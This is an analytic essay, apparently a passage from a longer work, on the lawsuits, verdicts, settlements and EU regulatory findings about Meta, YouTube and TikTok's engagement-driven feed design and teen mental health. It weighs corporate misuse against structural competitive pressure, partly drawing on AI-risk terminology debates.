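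Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers sued over the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case go to trial. She held that K.G.M. had offered evidence that such features harmed her independently of anyone's posts (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*). The jurors were instructed to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen.

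News accounts disagree about what the jury decided. Exlitem's *Jury verdict Meta and YouTube liable for minors addiction* reported that it did not find the companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The signed forms contradict this. The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, which in slightly simplified wording are:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
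2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Was Meta aware, or should it have been, that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or probably dangerous, to a minor using it in a foreseeable way?
4. Was Meta aware, or should it have been, that users would fail to see the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to warn adequately of the danger?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
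7. Was Meta's failure to do so a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and to the same questions about YouTube on that company's *Verdict Form*. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each answer. Ten agreed on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and nine on the damages.

On a third *Verdict Form*, about damages, the jury found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". This finding required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the other questions. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. It assigned 70% of each sum to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta took in more than $4.2 million from advertising every ten minutes,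 on average.

These answers do not exactly match the four states of mind. The first is a finding of negligence. The third and fourth apply both to a company that knew of the danger and to one that merely should have known. Michigan Public reported that the jury concluded the companies deliberately built their apps to be addictive, but the court did not ask the jury that question.

The jury also found malice, oppression or fraud. Under California law, malice includes both intent to injure someone and despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. Conscious disregard requires awareness of the danger, which puts it above negligence and close to recklessness. The jury did not have to say which of the three applied, and it could answer yes without believing that anyone at Meta or Google wanted to hurt a child. Although the verdict does not support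 the claim that harm was the companies' purpose, it strongly supports the claim that both ignored a danger they knew about.

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Meta ran Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors, and that YouTube put profits ahead of their safety, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents K.G.M.

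Meta appealed in July, and YouTube soon did the same, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict is therefore not final, and jury verdicts do not bind other courts. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Scientific American that appeals courts generally defer to juries on evidence and causation. He expects the companies to have a better chance on legal questions, where they can argue that design and content are inseparable.

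### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. He alleged that the company made false public statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated the sexual exploitation of children (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). This accusation has an advantage over K.G.M.'s, because a company that tells parents its app is safe when its own tests suggest otherwise has deceived them whether or not their child comes to harm.

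The New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that the case had two phases. In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. On 24 March it found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the jurors determined Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. This finding is closer to the definition of corporate misuse than anything on the Los Angeles forms.

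In May Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury, to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. On 6 August he ruled that they were, and called them "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. A company can create a public nuisance without meaning to, so the ruling is stronger evidence of harm than of intent.

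Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. He cut it to five years and reduced the amounts further because other platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, had contributed to the harm. For five years Meta must also:

- stop most notifications to under-18s in New Mexico at night and during school hours
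- hide like counts on their accounts unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day
- ask for proof of age from users it believes are under 13.

He refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms. He called the state's proposals vague and thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay. The evidence had convinced him that these features help make the apps "highly rewarding psychologically and neurochemically" for adolescents, but the whole industry uses them, and he thought restricting only Meta could threaten the company's viability.

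Meta said it would appeal. If it posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal, so teenagers in New Mexico may wait a long time for any of these changes. The penalty and the fund total $942 million, about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* covers a separate, larger New Mexico ruling on Meta's statements about data privacy.

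### Did the feeds make teenagers ill?

Much of the second premise depends on whether these platforms damage teenagers' mental health, because a company cannot know about a harm that isn't happening. Meta's spokeswoman said after the Los Angeles verdict that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

In K.G.M.'s own case, the defence had considerable evidence to draw on. Its lawyers pointed to verbal and physical abuse by her mother, a father who left when she was three and a sister with an eating disorder. They said that social media came up only a little in her treatment, that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, add that, by YouTube's figures, she spent an average of about one minute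 a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

But K.G.M. had to prove only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. A painful childhood does not rule that out, and may make a child more susceptible. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that there is ample evidence that these designs affect vulnerable children more. Still, nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram, and a jury's finding about one person cannot establish how these designs affect most teenagers.

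Surveys cover many more of them. Biedscheid relied on an analysis of New Mexico survey data by Zachary Ward, an expert witness, who estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that would not exist without social media. Among children with such a concern, he put the share who would otherwise not have had one at 21%. Epidemiologists call this an attributable fraction:

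attributable fraction = (actual cases − cases that would have occurred anyway) / actual cases

Ward's two figures together imply that about 48 in every 100 children have a concern and that 38 of them would have had one anyway. The difference is 10, and 10/48 is 21%. He also made separate estimates for particular problems:

| Problem | Share attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |
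| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Anxiety | 20% |
| Sleep deprivation | 15% |

This argument depends on the figure of 38 children, which has to be estimated because nobody can count it directly. A researcher might compare children who use social media a lot with similar children who use it little. But if unhappy children turn to their phones for comfort, many of the heavy users will have been unhappy already, and the estimate will be too high. Meta's expert, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's analysis, but Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. A judge has to choose between the experts in front of him, and his choice does not settle the scientific question. Ward's figures also cover social media as a whole, so they don't show how much Meta contributed, let alone its ranking.

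The first half of the causal claim, that design increases the time people spend, has good support. People with chronological feeds spend substantially less time on the platforms. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also tested Purpose Mode, a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations from social media sites. Participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites and felt less distracted. The study was small, but Meta made the same connection in its own presentation on notifications.

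The second half, that more time makes people ill, has weaker support. When adults gave up Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, their well-being improved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average. But 13-year-olds may be more vulnerable than adults, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Livingstone adds that it is unclear which features harm children most, because if the features do harm in combination, the evidence for each one alone will look weak.

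On this evidence, the platforms probably contribute to mental illness in some teenagers, but possibly far fewer than Ward estimates. The companies could therefore reasonably have doubted in, say, 2019 that their feeds were causing depression on a large scale. They had less excuse for not trying to resolve that doubt. Meta, for example, could have run an experiment to see whether fewer notifications improved teenagers' sleep and mood.

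Some of the charges do not depend on this dispute. Lost sleep and contact with a predator are harms whether or not depression follows. A company that misleads parents wrongs them even if their children are unharmed.

### Safety tools

Both companies told the Los Angeles jury about their efforts to protect children. Li listed YouTube Kids, parental controls, notification limits and "quiet hours", some more than a decade old, and admitted that they were imperfect. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, asked jurors to consider whether the company was "on the right path", and cited testimony, some from whistleblowers, that Meta had not been trying to harm anyone. In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, restricting who can contact young users and what they can see.

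These measures are good evidence against an intent to hurt teenagers, because a company with that intent would not pay people to protect them. But they do little to show ignorance of the harm, since a company would build quiet hours only if it had noticed that notifications disturb people at night. K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, called the tools "band-aids".

A company's choices when safety and engagement conflict matter more. Parental controls barely reduce engagement if few parents turn them on. A default that silences the app overnight would reduce it more and protect more children, including those whose parents have never opened the settings. Béjar's account suggests that Meta tended not to adopt the effective versions of its safety features. If so, its safety teams may have worked sincerely for years while the company knowingly accepted most of the harm they were trying to reduce.

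### Can a court judge the design without judging the speech?

The free-speech objection concerns the legal theory in both cases, and some people who dislike Meta support it. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Meta a terrible company but asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the features do harm only through the content they deliver, and a lawsuit over design is really a lawsuit over speech. If courts accept such lawsuits, any forum that sorts its posts or email service that filters spam may have to defend those choices in court.

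Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also thinks there is no real line between design and content. In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, he warns that changes made in response to the verdicts will almost certainly harm communities that benefit from social media and were not represented at the trial. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may depend on the same features that kept K.G.M. awake.

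Masnick's example shows that the features are not enough to cause harm by themselves, but they may still contribute to it. Similarly, a slot machine that never paid out would not hook anyone, but on machines that do pay out, the speed of the reels affects how much people lose. The way to find out what a feature contributes is to change it while keeping the posts the same. This is easy to do with notifications, since an app can deliver the same message at seven in the morning instead of at midnight. It also works for autoplay, because the next video is available whether or not it starts automatically.

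Ranking fails the test because changing the formula changes which posts people see. Biedscheid made a similar distinction, restricting notifications, total hours and like counts but refusing to restrict the algorithms. Other judges disagree. On 5 August, a day before his ruling, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech.

The objection is therefore strongest when applied to engagement ranking itself, and neither case did much to overcome it there. K.G.M.'s complaint included recommendations among the features, but the jury gave one answer about Instagram's "design or operation" as a whole, so it may have blamed the ranking, the notifications or the combination. The objection is also about what courts may punish, and a newspaper that knowingly frightens its readers with exaggerated crime stories may be within its legal rights and still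 be treating them badly.

### Is a known side effect misuse?

There is fairly good evidence that companies knew of some harms, but little evidence that they meant to cause harm. Whether that amounts to misuse depends partly on what the word means. David Krueger, who led the study of hidden incentives in recommender systems, discusses a similar problem in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post about AI that might cause human extinction. He argues that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted. He expects neither, and thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large personal benefit.

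Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked what to call a disaster that the people who switched on the AI did not want. Krueger replied, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Byrnes objected that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Someone who drives with his eyes closed for a dare and hits a shop has had an accident that is entirely his fault. Byrnes would use "accident" for every bad outcome a system's designers never wanted, however reckless they had been.

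Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that "accident" implies blame when it is applied to products already on the market. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them. Shah thought the word "structural" instead suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong.

Much of this disagreement is about words. All three would blame a company that ignored an obvious danger, whatever they called the result. Byrnes would call Instagram's effect on a sleepless 14-year-old an accident, though one for which Meta may be fully responsible. Krueger would call it neither an accident nor misuse, since nobody at Meta set out to keep her awake.

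But separating known side effects from unknown ones is useful in practice. A company that has known about a harm for years, like Korinek and Balwit's operator who is content with his results, is more likely to respond to outside pressure than to another study. In this respect, a side effect that a company knows about and tolerates is much more like deliberate misuse than a mistake.

Knowledge of harm alone is too broad a test, though. Carmakers know that some of their customers will die on the road, and nobody calls selling cars misuse. As the climbing gym example suggests, a company misuses its system when it knows of a serious harm, could greatly reduce it at a reasonable cost, and carries on for its own benefit without the informed consent of the people at risk. Intending the harm makes the misuse worse but isn't necessary.

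Meta's midnight notifications to teenagers fit this description fairly well. Its staff understood how notifications brought teenagers back and had studied late-night use, and silencing the app overnight is technically simple. The recommendations that led groomers to children also fit, if the people who could change them knew of the tests and were slow to act. On depression, the companies are more accurately accused of recklessness, because they had reason to suspect a harm whose size nobody had measured well. The case is weakest for the ranking of posts by predicted engagement. The best evidence there is still the 2018 formula and its slow correction, which concern falsehoods and political anger more than teenagers' health.

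Krueger granted that Shah had a point about blame but was reluctant to rely on it. He wrote that if people treat such harms as one developer's fault, they may overlook the incentives that push all developers towards less caution and conclude that developers just need to be more careful.

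## The case for structural risk

The structural explanation builds on Krueger's worry that blaming one developer hides the incentives acting on all of them. If this explanation is right, replacing Meta's managers with more scrupulous ones would have changed little, because competition would have pushed them to build much the same feed.

### Changing one actor at a time

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a structural perspective because the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse concentrates on the last step before a harm, when a system does something unintended or a person abuses it. The causes often go back much further. In one of their examples, the interlocking timetables of European railways before the First World War meant that armies had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a war.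 Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the trains worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the perspectives by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Changing the behaviour of a malicious user or a careless engineer could greatly reduce the risk that person creates, but a structural risk would stay basically the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

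A harm can have structural causes and also involve a mistake or misconduct. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category of risk. For example, the Uber self-driving car in a fatal 2018 crash detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering cutting their unit. The engineers made a dangerous choice, and other engineers in their place would have felt the same pressure. Similarly, evidence that competition pushed Meta towards engagement ranking would not show that Meta was blameless.

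The structural perspective covers influence in two directions. Technology can change people's incentives, and existing incentives can change the technology that people build.

Engagement ranking changed the incentives of everyone who posts. In a chronological feed, a political party's post reaches its followers whatever they think of it. Once reach depends on predicted comments and shares, a party that stays polite reaches fewer people than one that attacks. The Polish and Spanish parties that complained to Facebook's researchers described this pressure. They may all have preferred a calmer campaign, but no party could bring one about on its own. Ranking also changed incentives inside the companies. When a week's test can show that a new model adds 0.35% to viewing time, a manager has a reason to launch it that didn't exist before companies could measure such a gain.

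Advertising and competition influenced the design of the feeds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of monopolization for buying Instagram and WhatsApp, but a federal court rejected the claim in November 2025 because of competition from TikTok and YouTube, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). Judge James Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. Much of the rest went to short videos from strangers, which is what TikTok offers. Facebook and Instagram began as ways for users to keep up with people they knew, so their resemblance to TikTok is good evidence that rivals influence what Meta builds.

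### A trap for companies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two platforms compete for the same users, and each can choose a restrained feed or one that maximizes engagement. The table gives invented figures for each platform's yearly profit and for the time that users of both platforms later regret spending.

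| Platform A | Platform B | A's profit ($ billion) | B's profit ($ billion) | Regretted hours per day (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Restrained | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Engagement | Restrained | 14 | 5 | 90 |
| Restrained | Engagement | 5 | 14 | 90 |
| Engagement | Engagement | 8 | 8 | 100 |

If B is restrained, A can raise its profit from 10 to 14 by maximizing engagement. If B already maximizes engagement, A can raise its profit from 5 to 8 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both maximize engagement and earn 8 each. They would each have earned 10 if both had stayed restrained, because in this example two engagement feeds split the audience as evenly as two restrained ones but cost more to run and put off some advertisers.

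The last column applies Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. If A alone returns to a restrained feed, most of its users move to B, and regretted time falls only from 100 million hours to 90 million. If both change, it falls to 20 million. A rule that binds both companies can therefore reduce regretted time far more than either company can alone. For example, if maximizing engagement carried a yearly penalty of $5 billion, A's profit from it would fall to $9 billion if B is restrained and $3 billion if B is not. Restraint would then be more profitable for A in both cases.

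This conclusion depends partly on how readily users leave. Suppose A's users were loyal enough that it earned 9 with a restrained feed against an aggressive rival. A would then do better to stay restrained than to earn 8 with an aggressive feed, and it could no longer blame competition if it chose the aggressive one.

The other assumption is that both companies lose when both maximize engagement. Suppose instead that they earned 12 each that way. Their combined profit of 24 would be higher than in any other row, so a single owner of both apps would choose the same feeds. Users would be just as badly off, but the cause would be advertisers' demand for attention, and ending the competition would not help. The explanation could still be structural, because a business model is also a structure. But calling for the companies to cooperate would be useless, since they would gain nothing by it.

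Nobody outside the companies knows which set of numbers is closest to the truth. It would help to know how much activity moves when one app becomes less absorbing. The effect of one company's restraint on total use is:

reduction in total use = time cut on one app × (1 − share that moves to other apps)

If a limit cuts a teenager's Instagram use by an hour a day and 90% of that hour goes to TikTok, her total time on the two apps falls by 6 minutes, compared with 40 minutes if a third of it does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test clearly supports a structural cause only if the share that moves is close to 100%, and in many real cases it is probably somewhere between none and nearly all.

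### A trap for users

Users can also get stuck on a platform that many of them would be glad to see disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would need if the researchers were also paying others at their university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to students to have all participants deactivate, themselves included. Real money was at stake, so students had a reason to answer carefully.

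| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user wanted for quitting alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Users made worse off by the platform's existence | 64% | 48% |

A student can want $47 to quit Instagram by herself and still be willing to pay $10 for a month in which nobody has the app, without contradicting herself. If she leaves alone, she may stop hearing about parties and miss the jokes her friends repeat the next day, whereas if everyone leaves, people will arrange the parties some other way.

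This is a serious problem for the usual way of estimating a platform's value to users, which is based on how much money they would accept to quit while everyone else's use stays the same. By that measure, TikTok looks worth $59 a month to its average user in the experiment, but some of that sum compensates for a loss that TikTok's popularity creates for people who don't use it.

The result also differs from the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues measured. A time limit can help someone who scrolls longer than she meant to, but it does little for someone who stays because her friends are there. She would have that reason to stay even with perfect self-control.

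College students have unusually dense social circles, and the effect may be weaker among 50-year-olds. Four weeks is also a short time to find other ways of keeping in touch, which may have raised the amount students wanted in return for quitting on their own. More importantly for engagement ranking, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about entire platforms, and a chronological Instagram that everyone on campus used might be just as hard to leave. The experiment explains why users' departures put only weak pressure on a company to improve its feed, but it does not show that the ranking made users want to escape.

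### Meta's settlement with the states

The contract that settled a case against Meta in August 2026 is unusual evidence about the companies' trap. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland that month over harm to children. The trial was due to last through October, but on 26 August, less than ten days after it began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia.

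The states had accused Meta of using its platforms to ensnare young people while misleading the public about the risks, and of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of federal privacy law. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, so the settlement adds nothing to the evidence from the two jury verdicts on what Meta knew. It does show what Meta was willing to do alone and what it would do only if its rivals did the same.

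Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on the day the parties filed it. According to their joint motion, published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026), a court should approve such an agreement if its terms are fair and reasonable and do not conflict with the law or public policy. She did not have to decide whether Instagram had harmed anyone. Meta will not start paying a state until that state has its own judgment.

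The headline figure is $17.1 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) totals the payment schedules at $12.19 billion guaranteed, most of it in ten yearly instalments, and another $5.02 billion that depends on Meta's rivals. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. The guaranteed sum equals about 19 days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. The states may spend the money on crisis lines, after-school programmes and school counsellors, among other things.

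For users under 18, Meta must:

- cut off access to its apps by default after two hours a day in total
- block the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and silence most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours
- interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and display a notice after any 15 minutes without a break
- hide the numbers of likes and reactions
- remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
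- offer a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

Only a parent can loosen the time limit or restore like counts. Messaging, time in settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. When time runs out, Meta may not suggest that the teenager switch to one of these exempt activities or to another Meta app. It must also look for second accounts belonging to the same person, so that teenagers can't get more time by opening a new account.

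The time limit is stricter than the one in Biedscheid's order in New Mexico, which allows about three hours a day. The rule on feeds is much weaker. Meta has to ask new teenage users whether they want the chronological feed, without steering them towards either answer, and repeat the question every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. Parents who use the supervision tools can also choose the chronological feed for them, and everyone else keeps the engagement-ranked feed.

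Few teenagers may take up the offer. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* reports that a lawyer for the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about an earlier feature that suggested taking a break. Very few teenagers used it while it was optional. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, concludes that the system producing the harm "remains substantially intact" and notes that Meta can still collect data about teenagers' behaviour and use it to keep them in the app.

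An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Jeff Allen, of the non-profit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will not learn from the reports whether the changes worked.

### "Industry-Wide Adoption"

Some of the settlement's restrictions apply only if three competitors, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, accept similar ones. The agreement calls this condition "Industry-Wide Adoption".

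| | From the start | After Industry-Wide Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across all Meta's apps | 1 hour per app and 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration | 5 years | Up to the full 10-year term |

A competitor can meet the condition by signing a binding agreement with the state, becoming subject to a state or federal law with equivalent requirements, or adopting the measures voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify them. All three companies must do so, and each must check teenagers' ages at least as strictly as Meta does and accept at least five years of outside audits. The condition lapses if one of them drops out.

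A new app can also end the deal. The condition covers any video- and image-sharing service with at least 5 million teenage users a month in the United States who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it, four months in a row. The parties agreed that no other app met this definition in August. The definition excludes services whose main purpose is messaging, video editing, virtual reality, gaming or chatting with an AI, so teenagers could move their time to any of these without affecting the deal.

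For Meta to owe the $5.02 billion, competitors with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states at least as much as its conditional payments. The profit threshold effectively exempts Snap, which is far too small to meet it. Meta (2026) tells investors that the sum depends on YouTube and TikTok, with half tied to each. New Jersey stands to gain about $227 million if the condition is met, which gives its attorney general a strong financial reason to pursue both companies.

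Other terms protect Meta from the disadvantage of moving first. If a state later settles comparable claims with another company on easier terms, the state must offer Meta those terms too. This reduces the risk that Meta ends up like the platform in the payoff table that restrains itself alone and earns 5 while its rival earns 14.

Meta's public argument for the clause is structural. Meta wrote in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Taken literally, this means that all of the restricted time moves to other apps and that Meta's own two-hour limit will achieve nothing. Meta has an obvious interest in making this claim, but it will soon be testable, because most of the product changes are due by the end of February 2027. If researchers record teenagers' total phone use before and after the changes,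 they can estimate how much of the time cut from Meta's apps moves to TikTok and YouTube, provided those apps have not changed their own rules in the meantime.

Meta's competitors YouTube, TikTok and Snap did not respond to requests for comment for OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* that they were still silent two days after the announcement. Clay Calvert, of the American Enterprise Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the companies might object to the design changes or to a price of about $5.3 billion.

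A month later, TikTok settled with one state, Alabama, just before a trial, according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026). It agreed to usage limits and age verification for teenagers. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found that some of the settlement's wording is identical to Meta's. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Unlike Meta's condition, this one rewards a state for bringing in other states and doesn't require any other company to change.

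Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors. The arrangement may well be an effective way out of a competitive trap, because it gives each state a reason to impose rules on the company's competitors, which no single company could do. It also lets a defendant help write an industry's rules without a legislative vote. The newsletter Platformer argued that Congress should decide whether apps may send teenagers notifications after 10 p.m., and accused Meta of presenting a prisoner's dilemma as moral leadership.

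### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act already applies to all the large platforms at once. It requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to children, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being. Their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and the Act lists changes to recommender systems as one option.

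A company can breach the EU's Digital Services Act without intending the harm or knowing about it. In an American trial, a company that never studied how its notifications affect sleep can say that it did not know. Under the Act, failing to study a foreseeable risk is itself a breach. However, the European Commission can fine a company for a breach only if it acted intentionally or negligently, up to a maximum of 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

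During 2026 the Commission issued four sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta concerning design or children.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations |
| 29 April | Meta | Failure to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications |
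| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" created by the recommender system |

In the February findings, the Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had ignored signs of compulsive use such as the time children spend on the app at night. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested the company might have to change the basic design of the service, for example by introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommendations.

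The November findings concern the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission said that this repetition can damage users' mental health, especially that of children and vulnerable adults. Biedscheid refused to require changes to Meta's algorithms partly because of American protections for speech and platforms. European regulators have more freedom to require such changes.

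All of these findings are preliminary. A company can inspect the Commission's evidence, respond and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to rule against it. The November findings also concern whether TikTok assessed and reduced a risk, which is easier to establish than whether its feed made particular people ill.

"Systemic" in the Act differs slightly in meaning from "structural", because the Act makes each company responsible for the risks of its own service. TikTok cannot defend itself by arguing that its users would otherwise be on Instagram. But because every large platform has the same duties, a company that obeys is less likely to lose users to one that doesn't. The findings also give the structural explanation some support. Regulators objected to the same three features at companies with different owners in different countries, as one would expect if similar incentives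 produced them. Copying could also have produced them, but companies are unlikely to copy unprofitable features.

### Did Meta have room to act?

Critics of the structural explanation say it excuses companies that could have done better. Haley Hinkle, of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had always had ample resources to protect children better. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, agreed with the company that voluntary action by one company is not enough, but wondered "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

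Meta's finances support the critics. Competition leaves a company no choice only when its profits are so thin that any sacrifice would threaten its survival. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's operating margin was 31% even after a legal charge of $2.4 billion. In 2018 it gave up 50 million hours of use a day and remained one of the most profitable companies in the world. In Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg declined to extend the limit on reshares in 2020 because of the effect on MSI, an internal measure, rather than the threat of losing users to a particular rival.

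The settlement also suggests that Meta could survive losing some of teenagers' time to TikTok, since it accepted the two-hour limit and the night block for five years whatever its competitors do. However, Meta agreed while on trial, when refusing could have led to a larger bill and stricter orders. In an ordinary year, with investors watching every quarter, it would choose to give up less.

The strength of this objection varies with the harm. No teenager would leave Instagram for TikTok because Instagram had stopped recommending her to adult strangers. Meta could have fixed those recommendations alone at little cost, and the harm would not have moved elsewhere, so competition is a poor excuse for them. Midnight notifications are a mixed case. If Instagram stopped sending them, it might lose some late sessions to apps that still did, but its users would have one fewer app waking them up. The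 structural explanation is most convincing for engagement ranking itself. If a feed holds people's attention less well, they spend less time on it every day, and much of that time can go to rival feeds on apps they already have.

Meta would still bear some blame even where the harm would have moved to other platforms. A landlord who rents out a flat with faulty wiring can't defend himself by pointing out that the tenant would have taken a worse one next door. But the worse flat matters to a government deciding how to make tenants safer, because prosecuting one landlord may achieve less than inspecting the whole street.

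### Can one company be the structure?

The test assumes that an agent is small compared with its surroundings, but a dominant firm can change its market. If Meta had turned off infinite scroll in 2015, rivals might have followed, or regulators might have questioned those that didn't. If so, changing one company's behaviour would have changed a great deal, so the risk would not have been structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition.

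The monopoly case is the best evidence against this objection. After a long trial with witnesses from across the industry, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) concluded that "Meta holds no monopoly in the relevant market", which includes at least TikTok and YouTube. It is convenient for Meta to cite the strength of its rivals, both to defend itself against the FTC and to explain why it cannot protect teenagers alone, but in the antitrust case a judge tested the argument against the evidence and accepted it.

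The ruling does not fully answer the objection. A company can set habits that others copy without being a monopoly. The court also considered Meta's position at the time of the case, but much of the modern feed took shape years earlier. Instagram and Twitter abandoned chronological order in 2016, before TikTok reached the United States. A company with that much influence over an industry's habits bears some responsibility for the pressure it later faces.

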